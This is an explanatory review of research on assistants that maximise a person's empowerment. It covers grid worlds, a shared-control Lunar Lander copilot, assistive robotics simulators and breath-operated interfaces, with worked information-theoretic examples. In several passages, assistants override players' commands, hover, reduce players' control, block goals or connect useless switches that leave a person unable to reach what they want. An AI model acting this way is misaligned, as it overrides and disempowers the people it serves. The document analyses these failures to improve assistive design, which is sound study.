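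Keeping the person's actions separate from the assistant's matters a great deal here. The person shut into a corner by two blocks, for example, has 0 bits of empowerment. With the blocks well out of the way, they could be in any of six cells after two steps, which is 2.58 bits, so clearing a path has a high value.

Now suppose the designer lets the modelled person push blocks by walking into them. With the blocks still in place, the modelled person can reach nine arrangements in two steps, or 3.17 bits, because the positions of the blocks count as well. Taking the blocks away would then appear to reduce the person's empowerment by 0.58 bits, so the assistant would have a reason to leave the person shut in.

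With the repertoires set correctly, the assistant got the person to the goal in every trial that started with them trapped in a corner, taking 5.24 steps on average. The rival that guesses goals also succeeded every time, in 4.35 steps, when it had two candidates and one was right. Its success rate fell to 92% when neither candidate was right, and to 90% when it treated every cell as a possible goal. These failure rates are much lower than those in the trials that started in the middle of the grid.

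Du and colleagues also ran the grid experiment with the variance shortcut from their lunar lander experiment. The assistant succeeded in 99% of corner trials and all of the central ones, but people needed 8.79 steps from a corner and 6.71 from the middle, more than with the proper count. With the shortcut, the assistant occasionally put a block on the goal, as the goal-guessing assistant also did.

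This is good evidence that an assistant can help without knowing the person's goal. But it doesn't test what happens when the assistant is wrong about which actions the person can take, because the same researchers wrote both the simulated person and the assumption about that person, and the two match exactly.

Franzmeyer and colleagues later ran the published code on two small grids of their own. On one, a door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch that the other agent can't operate. On the other, the helper can block the entrance to a dead end that the other agent needs to enter. They tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. The helper opened the door only at a horizon of 3 and kept clear of the dead end only at a horizon of 1, so none of the three settings worked on both grids.

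They suspect that the score mixes the two agents' empowerment. The state of the grid includes both agents' positions, so a helper that keeps its own options open can raise the score without helping anyone. If they are right, the assistant's actions can count toward the person's empowerment even when the set of actions attributed to the person is correct. Their own method therefore measures only the variety in the states that remains once the helper's actions are known. They didn't test this explanation of the failures separately. A short horizon alone could explain some of them, since their own helper also blocked the dead end at short horizons.

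The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* has since outperformed Assistance via Empowerment on grids with more blocks.

### One set of buttons for two pilots

In the second experiment, the person and the assistant share the controls of Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player has to land a craft between two flags. The main thruster is on or off and the side thrusters push left, right or not at all, which makes six possible actions. The player and the assistant, called the copilot, each pick one of the six at each moment. The copilot lets the player's choice through unless it rates that choice worse than the best one by more than a set margin. It receives information about how the craft is moving and the player's last 20 actions, but not about where the flags are.

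The copilot's bonus is the variance of where ten random flights end, so a craft in a given position and motion gets the same bonus whether the person flying it has full use of the controls or none. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the empowerment of player and copilot is "coupled", because they steer the same craft. In effect, what the craft can do is counted as what the player can do.

Before recruiting people, Du and colleagues tested the copilot with simulated pilots. They trained a good pilot that could see the flags and landed 58.2% of the time on its own, and then impaired it in four ways. Each impairment is a known difference between the pilot's assumed repertoire of actions and its real one.

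That difference is easy to calculate, although Du and colleagues didn't do so. A pilot with full use of six actions can send up to $\log_2 6$, or 2.58, bits to the craft at each step. The second column of the table gives the most that each impaired pilot can send, calculated with the capacity formula, assuming that the Noisy pilot's errors fall equally on the five wrong actions and that the Sensor pilot has two actions to choose from. The last three columns give the percentage of successful landings.

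| Pilot and its limit | Bits per step | No copilot | Plain copilot | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noop: does nothing | 0 | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Laggy: repeats its last action 85% of the time | 0.35 | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Noisy: takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 1.01 | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Sensor: steers left or right, never uses the main thruster | 1.00 | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

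The bonus helped three of the four pilots and made almost no difference to the Laggy one. The Noisy pilot, which had done worse with the plain copilot than alone, gained most. So the copilot could help even though its bonus took no account of what any of these pilots could do. The figures probably overstate somewhat how well both kinds of copilot performed, because Du and colleagues trained copilots with each of the pilots, tried every pairing, and reported the best result for each pilot. They also tried bonus weights from 0.00001 to 10 and kept the one that worked best, 0.001.

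For at least one pilot, the bonus must have worked without widening its options. The Noop pilot never does anything, so if doing nothing is all it can do, its empowerment is zero in every state and no copilot can raise it. Its landing rate still rose from 5.9% to 9.7%. The bonus probably helped by rewarding steady flight, which makes a craft easier for almost anyone to land. Du and colleagues report that stabilization emerged from the bonus without anyone programming it in.

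For this one pilot, we can estimate what the correct repertoire would have done. If "do nothing" were the only action, the ten simulated flights would be identical. Their variance would be zero everywhere, so the bonus would vanish, leaving the plain copilot. The wrong repertoire therefore seems to have produced better help than the right one would have, by about four percentage points. That is because this bonus happens to favour stability, so the result is not a general argument for assuming that a person has more actions than they do.

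The study with 20 people had a similar result. Each person practised for 25 games, then played 50 with each copilot without knowing how the two differed. Half of the group used the copilots in the opposite order. The success rate was 33% with the copilot that had the bonus and 17% with the other (standard deviations of 7 and 9 points), a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Players also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their control higher with it too (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked.

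In their comments, many said that the copilot with the bonus kept the craft stable but gave them less control over the side thrusters. Most could adapt to this, but it means that a copilot trained to increase people's empowerment helped them partly by taking away some of their actions.

It is also unclear how far each copilot adapted to its player. Du and colleagues trained every copilot for 500 games with the simulated Laggy pilot, then for 50 with the person. One of the paper's conference reviewers doubted whether the copilot learned anything in those 50 games. If it didn't, all 20 people flew with a copilot that had adapted only to the same slow, simulated pilot.

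The copied repertoire also helps to explain why the copilot overrode players and hovered when the bonus had too much weight. If the copilot blocks every input, the player can't affect the craft, so their true empowerment is zero. But as Du and colleagues describe it, the bonus comes from random flights of the craft with no copilot blocking inputs, so it stays high even when the player has no control. The calculation leaves out the assistant's own behaviour, which Salge and Polani's version includes.

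Another reviewer had predicted trouble with landing for a simpler reason. Flights that start near the ground all end in much the same place, so they earn little bonus. The same reviewer asked what a wheelchair with this bonus would do at a busy road. A proper crossing almost always leads to the other side, whereas entering traffic has many possible outcomes and so a large variance. The two explanations for the hovering could both be true. A repertoire that fitted the player would remove the first problem but leave the second, which requires a better measure than variance.

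### The missing comparison

These experiments don't show how a wrong repertoire affects landings, because Du and colleagues compared a bonus with no bonus and never one repertoire with another. A direct test would train two copilots for the Sensor pilot, one whose simulated flights use all six actions and one whose flights use only the actions that this pilot takes. Everything else would stay the same, so the difference in landings would show how much the error hurts or helps. Tests with the Noisy and Laggy pilots would need simulated flights that include those pilots' slips and delays.

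No known study makes this comparison, for Lunar Lander or any other task. Later work has mostly avoided the question. Franzmeyer and colleagues estimate another agent's options from how it behaves, so they don't need a list of its actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take the person's action set as given, and note that results proved for a modelled human apply to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. Heitzig and Potham also take a world model and a model of human behaviour as given, and leave testing their approach to a companion paper.

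## Leaving out strength, reach, speed and precision

A designer who gives the person their own list of actions, instead of copying the assistant's, can still describe the person's body incorrectly. For example, what someone can lift depends on the object's weight and distance and on how tired the person is. Weakness, short reach, slowness, tremor and fatigue affect different parts of the empowerment calculation, so leaving them out causes different mistakes.

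### Abilities that come and go

Weakness and short reach remove actions in some states but not in others. Suppose someone can lift a half-full pan but not a full one. They can leave the half-full pan on the stove or move it to one of three other places, which gives them 2 bits of empowerment. With the full pan they have 0 bits, so a robot could give them 2 bits by pouring out half the water. (These numbers, and those for the parcel and the wheelchair below, are invented.)

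A robot with a fixed list of the person's actions can't detect that pouring helps them. If the list includes lifting the pan, the robot's model gives the person 2 bits of empowerment both before and after the robot pours. If the list leaves lifting out, it gives them 0 bits both times. To capture the gain, the designer can make the list depend on the state, written $A(s)$, so that it includes lifting for the half-full pan but not for the full one. The designer can also keep lifting on the list and put the limit in the forward model, so that an attempt to lift the full pan leaves it on the stove. The result is the same, because an action that changes nothing adds no new outcome.

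Many of these limits scale with the body. In experiments that the psychologist William Warren published in 1984, short and tall people both judged that they could climb a step without using their hands if it was no higher than about 0.88 of their own leg length. By that rule, someone with 90 cm legs can climb a 70 cm step this way, but someone with 75 cm legs can't. A robot that stores a single maximum height for everybody will be wrong about one of them. A rule that uses only leg length will still misjudge a tall person with weak muscles.

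A slower person can take the same actions, but fewer of them in a given time. On an open grid, someone who takes one second per step can reach 41 cells in four seconds, while someone who takes two seconds per step can reach only 13.

Fatigue makes the actions available to a person depend on what they did earlier. Someone on the ground floor of a five-storey building who can climb two flights of stairs before needing a long rest can reach three floors, including the ground floor, which is 1.58 bits. If they climb one flight to fetch a parcel and come back down, they can reach only two floors, which is 1 bit. A robot whose model records only the person's position gives the same estimate in both cases, so it has no reason to fetch the parcel for them. The designer has to add the person's remaining energy to the state, much as Salge's team had to make injury reduce what the player in their computer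 game could do.

### What a tremor costs

Tremor and poor balance leave a person's options in place but make them unreliable. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, give the example of an agent that can move up, down, left or right. If each move reliably leads to a different cell, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. Now suppose that a person with the same four moves slips 30% of the time, and that each slip is equally likely to take them in any of the three directions they didn't intend. Their empowerment is then

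$$\log_2 4-H(0.3)-0.3\log_2 3 \;=\; 2-0.881-0.475 \;=\; 0.64 \text{ bits}$$

The 0.881 bits are the uncertainty about whether the person slipped, and the 0.475 bits are the uncertainty about which wrong direction they went if they did. A model that leaves out slips still gives 2 bits, about three times the true figure.

So steadying someone's movements can help them more than opening new routes. The table compares four kinds of help for this person, assuming they slip just as often when they move in a new direction.

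| Help | Empowerment afterwards | True gain | Gain in a model without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a fifth direction | 0.84 bits | 0.20 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Open four more directions | 1.28 bits | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| Cut slips from 30% to 10% | 1.37 bits | 0.73 bits | 0 |
| Prevent slips completely | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | 0 |

Cutting slips to 10% helps more than doubling the number of directions, because it makes every existing move more reliable, while the new directions would be as unreliable as the old ones. A robot that ignores the tremor assigns no value to offering an arm to lean on, and will always prefer to clear another path. But halving the slips to 15% adds 0.51 bits, less than the gain from four more directions.

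The robot also needs to know which way the person slips. If every slip took them in the direction clockwise of the one they intended, they would have 1.12 bits of empowerment instead of 0.64. If every move went wrong in this way, they would have the full 2 bits, because someone who knows how they will veer can aim one direction counterclockwise of their target. The formula assumes that they compensate perfectly, which most people could not do.

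Over several steps, the standard formula can exaggerate the harm from a slip. It assumes that the person chooses the whole sequence of actions in advance, so a slip on the first step throws off everything after it. A real person would usually notice the slip and correct it, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of the formula that allows for this.

Salge and Polani point out that uncertainty lowers empowerment in the same way whether it comes from the world or from an undertrained model. A robot that has seldom seen someone walk may therefore rate a steady person as unsteady and offer support they don't need. Salge and Polani also give the example of an agent at the edge of a cliff. If it moves precisely, the edge does it no harm, because it never has to jump. If its movements are noisy, it might fall, so its empowerment is higher slightly further back. A robot that models an unsteady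 person as sure-footed would see no danger in a route along the top of the stairs.

### The same world for three bodies

Salge and colleagues showed in block-world experiments how strongly empowerment depends on the body. They gave the same controller to three simulated agents in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the bottom five layers. All three agents could move in four directions and pick up, place or destroy blocks. The climbing agent could also step up onto a block, the flying agent could move up and down, and the non-climbing agent could do neither. On each turn, for each available action, the controller simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted the different places where they ended. It then took the action with the highest count.

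After 1,000 turns, the climbing agent had usually dug into the earth and built staircases from the blocks. The flying agent, for which blocks are only obstacles, had cleared the middle of the world and often left the corners standing. The non-climbing agent mostly stayed where it was, because it couldn't climb out of a hole. Someone who saw only the blocks could have worked out how each agent moved.

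Salge and colleagues also calculated how much empowerment the other two bodies would have had in each agent's place. The non-climbing agent had less empowerment in its own world than either of the others would have had there. The staircases the climbing agent built gave it more empowerment than they would have given the other two, and the space the flying agent cleared suited only the flying agent. An assistant that mistook a climber for a flyer would therefore tend to remove the stairs.

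These results are good evidence that the body determines which changes count as improvements. They are weaker evidence about how much people would lose from a wrong assumption about their bodies, because they come from typical runs in a tiny world where each agent had an exact model and was working for itself.

Another problem is that the standard measure counts places an agent can reach but not return from. The non-climbing agent's estimate included places below ground because it could have dug down to them, although it could never have returned. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative called sustainable empowerment, which counts only the places from which an agent can get back to where it started. The difference could matter a great deal for people. A wheelchair user, for example, may be able to get down a high kerb but not back up, and the standard measure counts the road below as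 an option like any other.

### How crowd-navigation robots model pedestrians

Studies that apply human empowerment to moving people leave out most of these limits. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020) trains a simulated robot to cross a crowd of five pedestrians, rewarding it for reaching its goal safely and for keeping the pedestrians' empowerment high. A pedestrian's action is a pair of numbers, so it can point in any direction. The estimate of each pedestrian's empowerment starts from a map of their neighbours' positions and speeds, which includes nothing about the pedestrian's own body. Two people with the same neighbours therefore get the same score, even if one is jogging and the other is pushing a walking frame.

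The simulated pedestrians follow ORCA, a fixed rule under which each agent does its share of avoiding collisions. They don't stumble or tire. With the empowerment robot in the crowd, they took 9.1 seconds on average to reach their goals, the same as when they couldn't see the robot, and 10.7 seconds with the strongest rival method. The robot needed 10.9 seconds, against 10.6 for the rival, so it lost 0.3 seconds but saved each pedestrian an average of 1.6. Thirty people also steered one of the pedestrians on a computer and rated the robot as more social than its rivals, but this didn't involve their own ability to walk.

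*In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar estimate to evaluate navigation methods instead of training one. It explicitly restricts human ability to motion, and its pedestrians also follow ORCA. Its forward model predicts a single next state, one time step ahead, so it cannot represent the uncertain outcome of an unsteady step. In 500 trials with each of four methods, average empowerment distinguished two of the methods from all the others. It also fell when pedestrians converged and when the crowd grew, as one would expect.

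A collision ends a trial early and may barely change the average, so a method that often fails can still get a high score. The measure doesn't account for the chance that the collision hurts the person and leaves them able to do less afterwards. Baddam and colleagues call their work an initial exploration and recommend studies with real users.

On a grid, someone on foot can stay put or step into any of the four neighbouring cells. A wheelchair user can stay put, roll forward or roll back, but has to turn before moving sideways. A robot that stops in front of either person removes one of their options. If it stops beside them, it removes one option from the person on foot but none from the wheelchair user. A robot that looks one step ahead and assumes everybody is on foot rates the two positions equally, even though stopping in front reduces the wheelchair user's empowerment by 0.58 bits.

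### How assistive robotics describes impaired bodies

Researchers who build robots for feeding, bathing and dressing describe bodies in much more detail, though not to measure empowerment. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulator in which robots help a person with six such tasks. The person has a male or female body of median size and one of three limitations, chosen at random. Weakness reduces the maximum torque of the joints to between 25% and 100% of normal. Limited range of motion reduces how far the joints can turn to between 50% and 100% of normal. Tremor moves the arm or head back and forth, up to 20° to either side of its intended position.

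How far a human joint can turn also depends on the position of the other joints. *Assistive Gym* models this for the arms with a neural network from *Data-Driven Approach to Simulating Realistic Human Joint Constraints* (2017), trained on recordings of people moving to distinguish possible postures from impossible ones. If a simulated arm enters an impossible posture, the simulator returns it to its previous one. The simulated person's available actions therefore depend on their state, at least within the arm.

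The tremor is less suitable for an empowerment estimate. Its size is fixed for each simulated person and its direction alternates at every step, so anyone who knew the size and timing could predict the result of every movement exactly. The movements would then be as easy to tell apart as without a tremor, and the formula would show almost no loss of empowerment. A designer would have to make the shifts random to represent unreliable movement.

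Erickson and colleagues also show how much it matters whether the robot can expect the person to move. They first trained robots to help a person who held still, then trained the robot and the person together, giving the person's arm and head just enough strength to lift against gravity. The best robot's success rate rose by an average of 30 percentage points across five tasks. It rose from 24% to 81% for bathing and from 26% to 89% for dressing. The researchers left out the sixth task, lifting the person's arm back onto the bed, because a person with even this little strength often did it without the robot.

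These gains probably overstate what would happen with real people, because the simulated person learned to cooperate with that particular robot. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) let eight people take the simulated person's place through virtual reality and found significant and unexpected shortcomings in the robots trained in *Assistive Gym*.

*RCareWorld* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2022) models six individual care recipients from clinical data, with conditions that include stroke, spinal cord injury and cerebral palsy. For each person's joints, it records an active range of motion, which is how far the person can move the joint alone, and a passive range, which is how far a caregiver can move it for them. Only the active range belongs in the person's repertoire. Using the passive range would be another way of crediting the person with the assistant's abilities, because someone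 else has to make the extra movements.

The strength figures are less certain because they come from manual grading of muscle groups, a method Ye and colleagues describe as subjective. *RCareWorld* also includes homes at three levels of accessibility, with doorknobs in the first, levers in the second and sliding doors in the third. Designers can therefore study a body together with the obstacles it faces.

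Measuring someone's range of motion directly usually takes an expensive motion-capture laboratory. *GRACE* (Liu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts it from standard tests that occupational therapists already use. A neural network takes the test scores and a posture of the right arm, given as four joint angles, and predicts whether the person can reach that posture unaided. The researchers trained it on 11 people aged 20 to 30. Each took the tests under four conditions in random order, one without restrictions and three with resistance bands arranged to imitate common impairments. An occupational therapist on the project judged the imitation realistic, but none of the 11 people actually had these impairments.

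### From a body model to a repertoire

Models like these could supply much of what an empowerment estimate needs. An assistant could list the arm postures a person can reach, simulate what each would do in that person's kitchen, and count the different results. It would have to count results rather than postures because hundreds of postures may put a hand on the same light switch. Nobody seems to have connected such a model to an empowerment estimate, so it is unknown how much doing so would improve the assistant's help.

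The network of Liu and colleagues classifies each posture as possible or not, but doesn't predict how quickly the person can get into it, what they can carry or how precisely they can move. *Assistive Gym* gives each person only one limitation, although someone recovering from a stroke may be weak, stiff and slow at the same time. Its bodies are also median-sized, so an empowerment estimate based on them would assume that many shorter people can reach shelves they can't. Neither these two systems nor *RCareWorld* models fatigue.

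Some newer work addresses parts of this. *Log2Motion* (2026) uses a simulated body with muscles to reconstruct people's movements from records of their touches on a screen. As future applications, it proposes adjusting the body to represent tremor, muscle loss or a prosthesis, and adding outside forces to represent the jolting of a walk. *Modeling Personalized Difficulty of Rehabilitation Exercises Using Causal Trees* (2025) estimates how difficult a reaching exercise is for a particular person, using data from 15 people who had had a stroke and a baseline from 10 who had not. Its data reflect real impairments, and a degree of difficulty is more informative than a yes or no about whether the person can do the exercise.

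A handover experiment suggests why difficulty matters. *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments* (2025) blocked seated participants' wrists with a rigid link and compared two ways for a robot to choose a handover point. One picked the feasible point closest to the person's hand, and the other took the blocked wrist into account. With the first method, participants bent their elbows and shoulders significantly more, especially if they were tall, and their wrists moved slightly despite the link. The methods also differed in other ways, so accounting for the wrist may not explain the whole difference.

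A robot may be able to hand a person an object in two ways, one easier for the person than the other. If the person can take the object either way, both handovers get the same empowerment estimate. The measure doesn't include effort, so even a perfect model of the person's body wouldn't make the robot choose the easier handover.

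## Leaving out the device the person acts through

Many people operate an assistive robot through an interface such as a joystick, headrest switches or a tube they breathe into. An assistant with a perfect model of such a person's body could still misjudge their empowerment, because the robot responds to the interface's signal and not to the body. The person also has to know what each signal does.

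### From intention to effect

*Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) breaks a single command into steps. The person wants the robot to do something, such as move left. They choose a physical action they believe will cause this, such as a soft puff into the tube, and try to perform it. The interface registers a signal, and the robot carries out the command its designers assigned to that signal.

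A command can go wrong in two ways before it reaches the robot. The person may misremember the mapping and choose the wrong action, or they may choose a soft puff but blow too hard. Gopinath and colleagues model these errors separately. For an intended command $a$, an intended physical action $\phi_i$ and a registered signal $\phi_m$,

$$p(\phi_m\mid a)=\sum_{\phi_i} p(\phi_m\mid \phi_i)\,p(\phi_i\mid a)$$

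where $p(\phi_i\mid a)$ describes what the person knows about the mapping, and $p(\phi_m\mid\phi_i)$ describes how faithfully their breath and the tube reproduce what they meant.

A pilot study suggests that how a device's signals map to commands matters at least as much as the movement used to operate it. The study compared a joystick, a head array (switches around the head) and a sip-and-puff tube on two computer games. The joystick and head array can normally signal more directions than the tube. When the researchers gave both devices the tube's more limited mapping, people did worse with them, and the differences between the three interfaces largely disappeared.

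### What four breath signals can carry

Let $X$ be the physical action a person intends, $Y$ the signal that the interface registers and $Z$ the effect on the world. In a given situation, $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, because the robot has no other access to what the person is doing. We can split the information that $X$ gives about $Y$ and $Z$ together in two ways:

$$I(X;Y)+I(X;Z\mid Y)=I(X;Z)+I(X;Y\mid Z)$$

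The term $I(X;Z\mid Y)$ is zero, because someone who already knows the signal learns nothing more about the effect from the intended action. The term $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ can't be negative. It follows that

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

The data-processing inequality holds no matter how the person chooses their actions, so their empowerment over a single command can't exceed the capacity of the interface.

The tube that Gopinath and colleagues used has four signals: hard sip, soft sip, hard puff and soft puff. Without errors, it would carry 2 bits per command. But breath is difficult to regulate, and the researchers list fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw as further causes of mistakes. Suppose the tube registers the wrong signal 10% of the time, and each of the other three is equally likely (an invented rate). Its capacity is then

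$$\log_2 4-H(0.1)-0.1\log_2 3 \;=\; 2-0.469-0.158 \;=\; 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

If the errors only ever confuse hard with soft, and never a sip with a puff, the capacity is 1.53 bits.

This calculation doesn't include the number of motions the robot can make. An arm with seven joints that each turn both ways has 14 basic motions, or 3.81 bits. An assistant that treats those motions as the person's own actions overestimates the person's empowerment by 2.43 bits per command.

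Leaving out the device can lead an assistant to give the wrong help. Suppose the four signals already have four different effects, and the assistant can either fit a tool that doubles the arm's motions to 28 or replace the breath sensor with one that errs only 2% of the time. The tool would add nothing to what a single command can do, while the new sensor would add 0.45 bits. If the assistant's model leaves out the tube, the assistant will estimate that the tool adds 1 bit and the sensor adds nothing.

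The limit applies to each command, so a person can still choose among many motions by taking longer. Ten commands through the noisy tube can carry up to 13.7 bits. *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface* (2020) compares two ways of doing this with a JACO, a robot arm for people with disabilities. In the usual commercial version, the available types of motion light up in turn on a screen, and the user exhales when the one they want is lit, so the timing of the breath also carries information. In the other version, each type of motion has its own sequence, such as three sips for forward and backward. Sequences of three sips or puffs can distinguish eight types of motion. Either way, the person spends time selecting a motion before the arm moves, so an assistant that counts every motion as one step will overestimate what they can do in a minute.

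### Steering with noise and delay

Interface researchers began measuring users' empowerment before most of the assistants described so far existed. In Trendafilov and Murray-Smith's *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control* (2013), 12 people used a touchscreen phone to keep a car on a road that moved randomly from side to side. They could steer left, steer right or do nothing. They drove under three conditions for two minutes each. In one, the controls worked normally. In another, the car also made random jumps about as large as the steering movements. The third had both the random jumps and a delay of ten steps, or about 0.3 seconds. The researchers calculated empowerment for a single step (converted to bits here) and asked participants which condition they liked most and least.

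| Condition | Empowerment | Liked most | Liked least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.58 bits | 9 people | 1 person |
| Random jumps | 0.49 bits | 3 people | 4 people |
| Random jumps and delay | 0.06 bits | 0 people | 7 people |

As empowerment fell, people spent more time off the road on average, felt more frustrated and rated their own performance lower. They made significantly fewer errors with normal controls than in either other condition. A model that only counted actions would not have predicted these differences, because every condition had three actions.

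The experiment is weaker evidence that empowerment is the right way to combine noise and delay. Almost any sensible measure would rank these three conditions in the same order. The researchers also changed the display, hiding the car in a cloud of points that they made wider when there was a delay. People reacted to the disturbances differently from one another. Four moved their fingers nearly 20% less, three moved them at least 20% more, and the other five changed little. The calculation could not predict this because it doesn't model how a person behaves.

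Trendafilov, Murray-Smith and Polani (2015), in *Empowerment as a metric for Optimization in HCI*, proposed that designers use empowerment to choose between interfaces before testing them on people. They caution that the result is only as reliable as the model it is based on, and that accurate models take a lot of resources to build. Trendafilov and Polani (2019), in *Information-theoretic Sensorimotor Foundations of Fitts' Law*, applied the measure to the body's own noise during arm movements, but only in simulation.

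### Correcting the signal

With a model of how a person's signals tend to go wrong, a system can try to infer what they meant. Gopinath and colleagues first measured both kinds of error for each of ten participants. To test knowledge of the mapping, they displayed a command and asked for the matching breath action. To test execution, they displayed the name of a breath action, such as "soft puff", and recorded what the tube registered. Their system then used Bayes' rule to infer the most likely intended command from each signal. If that command didn't match the signal and the inference was certain enough, the system either blocked the signal or replaced it with the one for the inferred command.

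Participants steered a simulated robot that could move in two directions and rotate. The tube could control only one of these at a time, so they had to keep switching between modes. Each person completed 12 trials with no help, 12 with blocking and 12 with replacement, and had up to 50 seconds for each trial. With replacement, they finished sooner, succeeded more often and reported less mental effort. With blocking, they took even longer than with no help, because the robot did nothing until they found the right signal. In successful trials without help, they switched modes up to three times as often as necessary.

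The data-processing inequality still holds when the system replaces signals. The extra accuracy comes from information the system already has about the task, which in these trials included the optimal mode switches. Better performance is therefore not evidence of greater empowerment. If the system could always identify the best next command with certainty, it could replace every signal and complete every trial, but the person would have no influence over the result and their empowerment would be zero.

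In simulations with an artificial user, the benefit of both kinds of help shrank as the user's knowledge of the mapping got worse. The researchers concluded that people need proper training before they use the system. Participants in the study with real people had to repeat the training until they reached a minimum proficiency, so that study doesn't show how well the correction works for someone who is still confused about the controls.

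### Learning what a person's signals mean

Two projects from 2022 tried to adapt the mapping to the person. In one of them, *ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022), people controlled a simulated seven-joint arm with their gaze. The system had to turn each webcam image of the eyes, encoded as 128 numbers, into forces at the joints. Before anyone used it, the system practised tasks such as flipping switches with the arm and learned to describe each behaviour with a code of three numbers. It then only had to learn which code a person's gaze stood for. At the end of each attempt, the person pressed a button to report success or failure. Once they succeeded, the system could infer what they had wanted in the earlier attempts and learn from those failures too.

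Twelve people used the system for about ten minutes per task. Most of them flipped the right switch or reached the right bottle more often than with a version that didn't adapt after an initial calibration, and they felt more in control. The researchers also ran simulations in which an artificial user signalled the target's position, with random noise added, instead of looking at it. In the switch task, the success rate was 83%, compared with 50% without adaptation and zero when the system had to learn everything from scratch. The artificial user's signals were equally informative in each case, but a poor mapping wasted more of that information. An assistant that estimated empowerment from the signals alone, without considering the mapping, would give the same figure for all three cases. The method needs a list of practice tasks and a person who is willing and able to report whether each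 attempt worked.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, wanted to do without such reports. They considered choosing the mapping that gives the person the most influence over the next state, but saw a problem. If someone shuffled the keys of a keyboard at random, each key would still produce its own letter, so this influence would be the same as before, although hardly anyone could type on it. Their solution relies on the assumption that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them. They therefore add a term for how closely the person's commands $x_t$ follow the current state $s_t$:

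$$I(s_t;x_t)+I(x_t;s_{t+1}\mid s_t)=I(x_t;(s_t,s_{t+1}))$$

The researchers tested this score on 540,000 time steps from earlier studies in which people typed, played Lunar Lander or controlled a robot arm. Its average rank correlation with how well people did was 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. In each of the five tasks, people did best with the interface that scored highest. In one set of Lunar Lander data, though, the correlation was strongly negative until the researchers changed how far into the future the score extended. The assistant in that game prevented crashes by ignoring many commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it over the rest of the flight.

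In a further experiment, 12 people steered a cursor with a mouse whose directions the system had rotated. Rotation loses no information, so someone who knows the angle has essentially the same empowerment at any angle. But participants did much worse with random angles than with the ones the system settled on after trying up to 30. The system mostly settled on no rotation or a half turn. Participants said they could handle a half turn by doing the opposite of what they normally would, and that a quarter turn was hardest. This is the clearest evidence here that interfaces with equal capacity can differ greatly in how usable they are. However, the task was very simple, and participants' ratings of how much control they had did not differ significantly.

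The score also can't detect consistent mistakes. A person who always presses the same wrong key for each letter, without hesitating, gives commands no more erratic than a good typist's.

### A panel that controls the wrong things

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who cite the shuffled keyboard, prove how far information can diverge from success. Their board of switches, described earlier, illustrates one half of the argument, and a smaller panel can illustrate both.

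Suppose someone in bed wants either the headrest raised or the blinds opened, and the robot doesn't know which. A panel beside them has one button for the bed, one for the blinds, and three that each light a coloured lamp irrelevant to both goals. The robot can connect either the bed and blinds buttons or the three lamp buttons, and the person can press one button or none. Connecting the bed and blinds gives three possible outcomes, or 1.58 bits of empowerment, while connecting the lamps gives four, or 2 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore connects the lamps, and the person can't raise the headrest or open the blinds.

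Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for any number of goals $N$, switches $m$ and steps $T$. The switches provide $T\log_2(m+1)$ bits. The goals provide only $\log_2(NT+1)$ bits, because reaching a goal ends the episode, so the person can reach one of $N$ goals at one of $T$ steps, or reach none. The robot prefers the switches whenever there are more switches than goals, and the gap grows without limit as $m$ or $T$ increases. People could try to use the switches to signal what they want, but signalling one of $N$ goals takes only $\log_2 N$ bits, no matter how many bits the switches can carry.

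A designer could prevent this by not counting the lamps as outcomes. But they would have to know in advance that the lamps don't matter to the person, and a main attraction of empowerment is that it is supposed to work without such knowledge.

### A panel with crossed wires

Now suppose the robot connects the bed and the blinds but crosses the wires, so that the bed button opens the blinds and the blinds button raises the headrest. The person goes by the labels, so they never get what they want. Their empowerment is still 1.58 bits, because there are still three outcomes. The result still gives 1 bit of information about their goal, because an onlooker who knows about the crossed wires can tell from it which of the two things the person wanted.

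| Panel | Empowerment | Information about the goal | Goal attained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed and blinds, wired correctly | 1.58 bits | 1 bit | Always |
| Bed and blinds, wires crossed | 1.58 bits | 1 bit | Never |
| Lamps only | 2 bits | 0 | Never |

The same holds for any number of goals. Swapping which goal leads to which course of events doesn't change the possible courses or their probabilities, so the information between goals and events stays the same. If the swap affects every goal, and pursuing one goal never achieves another by accident, nobody achieves their goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which a correctly wired interface works 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. The events carry 0.9 bits of information about the goal whether or not the wires are crossed, but crossing them lowers the success rate from 90% to zero.

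They connect these quantities in a chain:

$$B(s)\;\le\; I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\le\; I(A\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathcal{E}(s)$$

Here $G$ is the person's goal, $A$ their actions and $\xi$ the whole sequence of states that follows. How reliably the person attains their goals gives a lower bound on the information $\xi$ carries about $G$. This is at most the information that $A$ actually carries into $\xi$, which is at most the person's empowerment.

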